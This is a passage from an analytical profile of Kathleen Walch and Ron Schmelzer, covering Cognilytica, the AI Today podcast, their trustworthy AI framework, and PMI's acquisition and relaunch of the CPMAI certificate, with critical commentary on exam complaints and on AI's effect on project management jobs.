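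The firm also surveyed more than 1,500 people about their organisations' plans. Just over 40% said they would implement AI by 2025, yet almost 90% expected to have a project in progress within two years. TechTarget's article attributes the contradiction to confusion about what AI is. A simpler explanation is that many respondents expected to run trials but didn't count them as implementation.

### AI Today and the next AI winter

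Schmelzer told Nevala that AI Today had reached 470 episodes, a little more than one a week since 2017. He also claimed "well over 100,000 monthly downloads" and a place among the top three AI podcasts, but didn't name the ranking. The number of downloads differs from the number of listeners, and people also download old episodes. If all 100,000 downloads had been for the four or five new episodes in a typical month, each would have averaged 20,000 to 25,000.

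The show kept its early mix of interviews and discussions. In the summer of 2024, AI Today aired interviews with Linda Yao of Lenovo about manufacturing and two people from Wisedocs about insurance, along with a series on uses of AI, including in sport and fitness. Other series covered generative AI and soft skills such as communication and collaboration. Some guests were customers, such as Sergio Villanueva-Meyer, a CPMAI certificate holder who was interviewed about AI in architecture and construction.

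Project failure was a regular subject. In one episode listed by AI Today, the hosts explained why the start-up motto "move fast and break things" doesn't work for AI, and repeated the 70% to 80% failure rate. In another, from July 2024, they told companies to skip the proof of concept, which shows only that an idea can work, and go straight to a pilot with real users. This advice fits CPMAI's emphasis on real conditions, but Fortune (2025) reported that companies' AI projects were stuck in "pilot purgatory".

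Walch and Schmelzer also asked whether AI was heading for another "winter", a collapse in funding and enthusiasm like the previous two. In AI Today's *Is the next AI Winter approaching?* they gave declines in investment, interest and research as reasons for a winter, though these are closer to symptoms than causes. They returned to the subject as guests on another podcast, in CNA's *AI Today, Tomorrow, & Forever*.

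The eighth season of their own show opened on 11 September 2024 with an episode on whether the mood was turning against AI. A year later, Fortune described growing scepticism among customers and investors, but said it was too early to tell whether an AI winter would follow. By December 2026 none had, and investment, interest and research were still growing.

### The trustworthy AI framework

Cognilytica used "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for AI that is ethical, responsible, transparent, governed and explainable. In *A Framework for Trustworthy AI*, Schmelzer and Walch (2025) explain that the firm compared more than 60 existing frameworks and guidance documents, standardised their terms and sorted their shared principles into five layers. Schmelzer told Nevala that the ideas are so closely connected that it is hard to act on all of them at once. With separate layers, an organisation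 can assign each one to the people best placed to handle it.

Schmelzer and Walch want project managers, product owners, data scientists, ethicists, lawyers, compliance staff and senior leaders to take part, but don't assign these roles to particular layers. The last column of the table shows one plausible way to assign them.

| Layer | Main question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Is the system fair, and could it harm people? | Senior leaders and ethicists |
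| Responsible | How do we use it safely and lawfully, and who steps in if it fails? | Product owners and lawyers |
| Transparent | Do people know that we use AI and what data it relies on, and can they refuse? | Product owners and lawyers |
| Governed | What rules apply, and who checks that we follow them? | Compliance staff and project managers |
| Explainable | Why did the system produce this result? | Data scientists |

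Suppose a retailer wants software to screen job applications. At the ethical layer, the retailer would ask whether its past hiring was fair, since the software will learn from those decisions. AI Today's *Trustworthy AI Series* sums up the responsible layer as "if you do AI, do it the right way". At this layer, the retailer might have a recruiter review every rejection. Transparency would mean telling applicants about the software and giving them a way to object. For governance, the retailer would keep records and have someone audit them.

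Explainability would let the data scientists find out why the software rejected a particular person. If the reason was a two-year gap in employment, the retailer would still have to decide whether such a gap should count, which is again an ethical question.

The boundaries between the layers are loose. Schmelzer told Nevala that transparency is about data, consent and the right to dispute a decision, and that how the algorithm works belongs under explainability, but the 2025 article lists "decision logic" and insight into how decisions were made under transparency. Schmelzer also put human accountability under transparency, while the article puts it under responsible AI. If a company gives each layer to a different team, two teams may each assume the other is handling complaints. The framework is safer as a list of questions for one team to work through.

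Because the list draws on 60 documents, it is less likely to omit a common concern. But it doesn't show which principles reduce harm, because organisations can agree on a principle that none of them has tested. Cognilytica also sold its own training and certificate, and the notes to an AI Today episode advised listeners who wanted a trustworthy AI strategy to "invest in" them.

### Advanced AI and the environment

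On Pondering AI, Schmelzer listed machines acting "without our control" and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the ethical concerns. He said they would not benefit humanity, "except for the people who might want it to be like that". He then discussed electricity, mentioning that Google was paying for new nuclear reactors and Microsoft for restarting one at Three Mile Island.

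Walch said that people using AI at a computer don't see the harm it does to the environment, and that the companies building it have little wish to tell them. She wanted people to keep raising this, along with ethics and responsible use, because otherwise "it's just going to get buried". Her own principles, published with Schmelzer in April 2025, include fairness, privacy and even avoiding major disruption to workers, but none mentions energy or the environment.

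Walch's views on advanced AI are less clear. In the 2025 article, she and Schmelzer wrote that harm is less likely to come from "rogue superintelligence" than from everyday missteps, such as untested systems and a lack of accountability. They gave no evidence for the comparison, though everyday failures are easier to find. An unlikely disaster may also deserve more attention than a common mistake if it would do far more damage.

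In her jobs column, Walch wrote that even "super-cognitive" AI would have relatively little effect on employment in government, healthcare, education and hotels. This suggests that she pictured very advanced AI as a better tool for human workers. It is unclear what she thought of the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### ATARC and the OECD

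Walch also advised on government use of AI through the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center (ATARC), an American forum for government, industry and academia. Her biography says she helped launch its AI working group and chaired it, but ATARC listed her and Schmelzer as the group's analyst co-chairs, alongside four government co-chairs from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the White House's fellowship programme and the Pentagon's AI centre. ATARC's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics Mission Area* lists her as analyst chair of that wider area.

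The working group's project teams covered subjects including ethics, data standards and office automation. Three other teams covered conversational AI, autonomous systems and predictive analytics, which closely match names among Cognilytica's seven patterns. Walch and Schmelzer may have brought the scheme to the group, although the terms were also in general use.

One of the groups in the wider area, on AI and data policy, wrote ATARC's *From Ethics to Operations* (2022). Its members found dozens of separate AI groups across the federal government and worried that their policies might conflict or leave gaps. They listed the kinds of AI policy a government needs and matched each to the federal bodies working on it, to show officials where nobody was responsible. They deliberately recommended no specific AI policy. The paper's survey of agencies is useful but a little careless. Its stated total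 of agencies with their own policies or technology is ten, but it lists twelve.

Walch's post doesn't show that she wrote any of this. One passage even partly conflicts with Cognilytica's case for CPMAI, because it says that developing an AI program is in many ways "no different from developing any software application" before it discusses what machine learning requires.

Her role at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, is less well documented. According to her biography, the OECD selected her in 2019 for its network of AI experts and for an expert group on AI risk and accountability. The date may be slightly early, because the network seems to have started work in 2020. The biography doesn't mention anything she wrote or presented there.

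## At the Project Management Institute, 2024 to 2026

PMI has served project managers since 1969 and is far larger than Cognilytica was. It sells courses and exams, and its best-known certificate is the PMP (Project Management Professional). Its chief executive, Pierre Le Manh, told Khelifi (2026) in the interview *Together, let us maximize project success and truly elevate our world!* that PMI had more than 763,500 members and that about 1.85 million people held an active certificate.

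### The purchase of Cognilytica

PMI announced the purchase on 19 September 2024 at its annual conference in Los Angeles. According to PMI's *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024), the institute acquired Cognilytica's courses and certificates, the AI Today podcast and thousands of pieces of research and teaching material. Walch and Schmelzer would join PMI. The announcement gave no price.

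PMI had started its own AI programme, PMIxAI, in 2023. The announcement also reported a survey of 500 project professionals, about two in five of whom used generative AI in more than half of their project work. That was an 86% increase since January 2024, which implies an earlier share of a little over one in five. If the survey is representative, project managers were taking up the tools quickly, and PMI wanted something to teach them. But CPMAI mainly teaches people to manage the building of AI systems, which is different from using ChatGPT to draft a project plan. Two months later, Walch said that about 95% of conversations about AI concerned tools that help people do their jobs.

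In PMI's *Preparing Project Managers for an AI-Driven Future* (2024), Walch and Schmelzer explained why they sold Cognilytica. Schmelzer said many people pursuing the CPMAI certificate already held the PMP, and some of them had suggested closer ties with PMI. He wanted to reach more project managers around the world. Walch also wanted the "respect and legitimacy" that PMI could bring, and said, "We could only go so far as Cognilytica". PMI's name makes employers more likely to recognise the certificate.

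### The founders' jobs at PMI

Dubai's project management forum gave Walch's full title at PMI as Global Head of AI Engagement and General Manager of PMI Cognilytica. In January 2025 *Interview #52 Kathleen Walch* shortened this to "Global Head and General Manager" of PMI, which would have put her in charge of the whole institute. By July 2025 she was Director, AI Engagement and Community. Her Thinkers360 profile dates that post from September 2024, but this is probably her current title applied to the whole period. An undated TechTarget biography gives her title as Director of AI Engagement and Learning.

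She was still Director, AI Engagement and Community on 5 June 2026, when PMI published an article by her, and nothing suggests that she had changed jobs by December. In *PMI and AI* (2026), an interview with the training company QRP International, she said that she leads PMIxAI and was starting an "AI Champions" programme with PMI's local chapters. Her work is for project managers and their employers. Mark Broome, PMI's first Chief AI Officer, is responsible for the institute's own use of AI and, according to PMI's *Mark Broome*, coordinates its AI plans.

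Schmelzer's position is less clear. PMI's *How to Avoid AI Project Failure*, an undated podcast page, describes him as director and general manager of PMI Cognilytica, and its biography gives his title as Director of AI Partnerships and Outreach. The Org's *Ron Schmelzer* combines these titles. He was still co-hosting AI Today in July 2025, but PMI's page for the show now lists only Walch. He may have left the podcast and stayed at PMI, or left both.

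### From CPMAI to PMI-CPMAI

On 30 September 2025 PMI replaced version 7 of the CPMAI certificate with PMI-CPMAI, changing what the initials stand for from "Cognitive Project Management in AI" to "Certified Professional in Managing AI". The name, which had referred to a method, now refers to a person who has passed an exam, though Walch still uses CPMAI for the method. In late 2024, before the change, Nevala admitted on Pondering AI that she had long told people the C stood for "certified".

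PMI offers a 21-hour course with an introductory module and one for each of the six phases. In Aleksic's *CPMAI V7 is now PMI-CPMAI*, a candidate partway through the old course asked about what he took to be a cut from 30 hours. PMI listed 22 hours of content for version 7, so the cut may have been much smaller.

The new exam gives candidates 160 minutes for 120 questions, or 80 seconds per question, up from 72 in the old one. According to Mastery Exam Prep's *PMI-CPMAI™ Overview*, 20 of the 120 are unscored trial questions. Candidates need no experience or earlier certificate, so someone who passes has shown that they learned the method but may never have run an AI project.

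The weights below come from the *PMI-CPMAI Syllabus & Domain Map*, a study guide that PMExams says follows PMI's official table. The last column shows the method's phases that roughly correspond.

| Exam domain | Weight | Closest CPMAI phases |
|---|---|---|
| Support responsible and trustworthy AI efforts | 15% | All |
| Identify business needs and solutions | 26% | 1 |
| Identify data needs | 26% | 2 and 3 |
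| Manage AI model development and evaluation | 16% | 4 and 5 |
| Operationalise AI solution | 17% | 6 |

Questions on business needs and data make up 52% of the exam, consistent with the founders' view that projects usually go wrong in those areas. The main exam now includes trustworthy AI, which Cognilytica had taught in its CPMAI+E add-on. On its pages about the new certificate, PMI doesn't say who redesigned it. Walch describes her own part as expanding its reach.

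Holders must earn 30 professional development units every three years, each representing an hour of learning, teaching, volunteering or similar work. Rami Kaibni, a regular contributor to PMI's forum, told Aleksic that renewal costs $60. Quoting PMI, he added that candidates could take the version 7 exam until 30 December 2025, and that those who passed had a year to upgrade for free and could keep the old certificate. The old CPMAI certificate doesn't expire but the new one does, which probably explains the earlier disagreement.

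PMI has since translated the course, exam and study materials into Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Latin American Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. In June 2026 PMI (2026) announced that the certificate had become "Awardable" on a Pentagon marketplace for AI products. This status lets federal agencies buy the training more quickly, but doesn't mean that any have.

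PMI advertises PMI-CPMAI as the only certificate designed for the full life of an AI project. In November 2026 the Association for Project Management, a British rival, launched two AI certificates of its own, which it announced in *Keeping people at the centre of AI-enabled projects* (2026).

### Complaints about the exam

Some candidates say that the official course doesn't prepare them for the exam. The most detailed complaint is *Sharing my CPMAI exam experience (two attempts)*, a post on PMI's forum by Roger Griffin, who runs his own company. He failed twice, and blamed himself for the first attempt because he had answered like an engineer rather than a project manager. Before the second, he worked through the whole course and PMI's practice tool, Study Hall, where he scored 86% on a full-length exam. He still found terms in the real exam that he hadn't seen in any of the official materials.

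Luis Branco, a business consultant, replied that an exam may use unfamiliar scenarios as long as it tests the skills in its published outline. He didn't think one person's experience showed that the exam and the course didn't match, but he agreed that candidates should be able to find out which outline applies on a given date. An anonymous candidate who had failed the night before thought the exam's "very specific verbiage" was meant to trick people. The candidate had also tried studying with PMI Infinity, PMI's AI assistant, and found many of its answers wrong. Another contributor advised candidates to rely on PMI's study notes and not their own experience.

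Griffin scored "Needs Improvement" in the exam on his strongest subject in practice, and "Above Target" on his two weakest. Chance could explain this suspicious-looking result, because each domain has few questions. Someone who averages 75% could easily get anywhere from 10 to 14 out of 16 in a single domain. PMI could settle much of the argument by publishing the pass rate and saying whether the outline has changed. Its announcement of the translations mentions an "updated" outline but doesn't give the date of the update.

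### How many people hold the certificate

Le Manh told Khelifi that PMI-CPMAI was PMI's fastest-growing certificate, but he didn't say how many people held it. New certificates tend to grow fast in percentage terms because they start with few holders. The number of people with any PMI certificate rose by about 120,000, or 7%, in a year. If PMI-CPMAI had gone from 2,000 holders to 6,000, it would have tripled while accounting for about 3% of that increase.

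He also said that more than a million learners had registered for PMI's online AI courses. That figure includes everyone who registered for any of the courses, whether or not they passed an exam.

PMI used to publish such numbers. In *Certification Statistics by Month and Year* (Anonymous, 2026), a member since 1998 reproduced a 2017 table that listed holders by certificate, down to one with only 454. A PMI employee replied with a link to the institute's quarterly totals. Kaibni asked whether PMI no longer broke the numbers down by certificate, and the thread ended after another member said he had the same concern.

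### AI Today after the sale

The podcast has changed more than the method. For most of its first year under PMI, Walch and Schmelzer continued their series on uses of AI, with episodes on subjects such as defence, law, mining and restaurants. The last dated episode with both hosts, on non-profits, came out on 9 July 2025. A week later Walch began a healthcare series without Schmelzer, made with the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, a health technology association.

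Avinash Dhanraj joined her as co-host for interviews recorded at Agile2025, a conference on agile development. Their guests included Jim Highsmith, who co-wrote the 2001 manifesto that gave agile its name. The subject suited PMI, which had acquired the Agile Alliance, an association for agile practitioners. Dhanraj appears on only three episodes in AI Today's episode list, and Walch has hosted alone since then.

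Guests now come mostly from organisations that use AI, and many hold the CPMAI certificate. They include project leaders at AstraZeneca, AT&T, Cisco and California State University. Johan Sporre of IKEA's largest retailer said AI now does 90% of the translation for 230,000 staff in 64 markets. Other episodes had little to do with CPMAI. ANSI's *PMI Podcast* (2026) describes one such interview, with the educator Katrenia Reed Hughes, about introducing underrepresented learners to AI early.

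Walch's interviews with certificate holders are better evidence of who uses CPMAI than anything Cognilytica published, because they identify users by name and employer. They are still weak evidence that the method works. Walch told QRP International that she interviews certificate holders to "showcase" how they apply CPMAI, so she has little reason to invite someone who followed all six phases and whose project still failed. Some guests also have ties to PMI. Vinay Babu Tarala of AT&T, who credits the certificate with transforming how he manages AI projects, is general secretary of PMI's Hyderabad chapter.

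PMI's *The Iterative Future of AI Projects* is a typical recent episode. It probably appeared around June 2026 if the show kept to its usual fortnightly schedule, as it came five episodes after an interview that Audible dates to 1 April. Walch's guest was Jürgen Eckhart, who manages engineering programmes at Google in Munich, including work on complying with European digital regulation. He previously spent ten years at Bosch and also lectures in project management.

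Eckhart said CPMAI had added to his "toolbox" by making him start with business value, good data and realistic expectations. He warned against treating AI as magic. Its output is probabilistic, so a team has to try something, look at the result and reassess. For that reason, he wants project managers to move from "delivery" to "discovery". They would hand routine work to AI and spend more time on collaboration and trust. He compared the present to the age of the fax machine, a transitional stage in which AI already reduces paperwork but its eventual uses aren't yet clear.

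His examples were meeting notes, reports on a portfolio of projects, and help with writing SQL, the language for querying databases. A project manager can use AI for these tasks in his own work without knowing anything about CPMAI, so the examples support Walch's advice on everyday AI tools better than they support her method for building AI systems.

### Advice to managers and staff

Walch's advice on those tools starts with senior managers. She told Pondering AI that staff will work out how AI can help with their own tasks, but only the people at the top can say whether the company intends to replace jobs. She opposes blanket bans because employees will keep using AI "under the radar", which leaves managers with the same risks but less knowledge of them.

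She tells organisations to first ask staff what wastes their time. If staff say meeting minutes, the organisation should buy a tool to write them and check whether it saves enough time to justify the cost. This is more useful than telling everyone to "use AI", because the organisation can see within weeks whether the tool worked.

Her rule for individuals is "never start with a blank page". She thinks AI should write the first draft of a document or a set of slides, and the person should then question it, improve it and take responsibility for the result. She described people sending out documents that still contained "insert company name here". Le Manh likewise told Khelifi that he considers himself accountable for anything he produces with AI.

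The two halves of this advice conflict a little. Someone who always starts from a machine's draft will catch a missing company name, but may not notice that the draft answers the wrong question. For work that depends on judgement, it may be worth spending a few minutes writing from a blank page first.

Checking everything is also harder with AI agents, because a person can read one report before sending it but can't read every message from an agent that deals with hundreds of customers a day. Owning the output then has to mean deciding what the agent may do, checking samples of its work and being able to stop it. Walch also warned Nevala about a New York City chatbot that gave people false information on tenancy law, which is an example of what happens when nobody does this.

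### Whether AI will only assist

Walch recommends promising that there will be no job cuts. Nevala doubted that promise because companies' public statements about the commercial benefits of AI often suggest that there will be cuts.

Schmelzer had just told her that people are happy to automate two hours of their own eight-hour day but feel threatened when an employer plans to replace a whole category of jobs, and that senior managers may like that part of AI. But automating part of each person's work can also eliminate jobs. Walch told PMI that meeting minutes might take up five hours of someone's week. If AI saves eight project managers five hours each, it saves 40 hours, or one full-time job. The employer can give the eight more work or employ seven. The software is the same either way, so the staff can't tell from the term "augmented intelligence" which will happen.

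The 2026 evidence on project managers is limited. In *Artificial Intelligence in Technical Project Management*, Aschenbrenner (2026) studied 26 incidents reported by five project managers in fields such as information technology and cybersecurity. AI mostly helped them with documents, data analysis, ideas and preparing decisions. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI creates value only when people check its work and someone is clearly responsible, which closely matches Walch's view. But the sample is too small to represent the profession, and because the study covers how working managers use AI, it can't show how many others have lost their jobs.

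PMI's *In an AI Economy, Judgment Is the New Job Security* reports that the institute granted 36% more PMP certificates in the first five months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and attributes the rise to workers trying to stand out in a disrupted job market. It also says that American PMP holders earn nearly 24% more than people without the certificate, but the holders may simply have more experience. PMI sells more certificates when people fear for their jobs, so it isn't a neutral source on how to keep a job.

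Walch told QRP International that AI will handle much of the routine work, such as status updates, scheduling and risk calculations, and that project managers will move from coordinating tasks to strategic leadership. She listed fear of losing jobs first among the barriers to adoption, and recommended clear communication and training. She treats the fear mainly as an obstacle, but it may also be a reasonable forecast, because a company that needed ten people to coordinate its projects is unlikely to need ten strategic leaders. Her prediction is believable for employers with more work than their staff can do, but less so for others.

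### Leadership and lasting skills

Walch's 2025 articles for Forbes made a similar case for putting managers in charge. According to Thinkers360's summaries, *Responsible AI Starts With Responsible Leadership* argued in August that the main question is whether a company should build an AI system, and that leaders rather than engineers should decide. In September she wrote that "AI-first" leadership depends more on mindset than on technical skill. In November, *Why Designing Scalable, Trustworthy AI For The Enterprise Is Critical* warned that companies in a hurry often forget to ask what problem they are trying to solve.

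She is right that engineers shouldn't have to decide alone whether a product is acceptable. But leaders can't decide well without them, since the answer often depends on how frequently the system fails and whom it harms. "AI-first" also seems to conflict with her method, which begins by asking whether a project needs AI at all. The two are compatible if "AI-first" applies to everyday tools that take a few minutes to try, and the question about need applies to systems that take months to build.

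*A Smarter Way to Build Artificial Intelligence Skills That Last* (Walch, 2026), her most recent dated article, sorts skills by how long they stay useful. Perishable skills, such as writing prompts for one model or building agents, are tied to particular tools. Durable skills come from frameworks and methods that can outlast the tools. Enduring skills include communication, ethical judgement and critical thinking, which she expects AI to make more valuable. She recommends learning some of each, because people who only chase new tools will always feel behind.

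The weakest part is the claim about critical thinking. In 2024 Schmelzer told Nevala that critical thinking was a human skill because machines were bad at it, citing a chatbot that couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". Models have since become much better at reasoning, so that argument no longer works. A better argument is that someone has to decide what the company wants and answer for the result, however well the machine reasons.

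Walch counts CPMAI among the durable skills. She has a point, since its six phases have lasted since 2018 and their basic structure dates to 1999. But PMI requires certificate holders to complete 30 hours every three years to stay current, nine more than the course takes.
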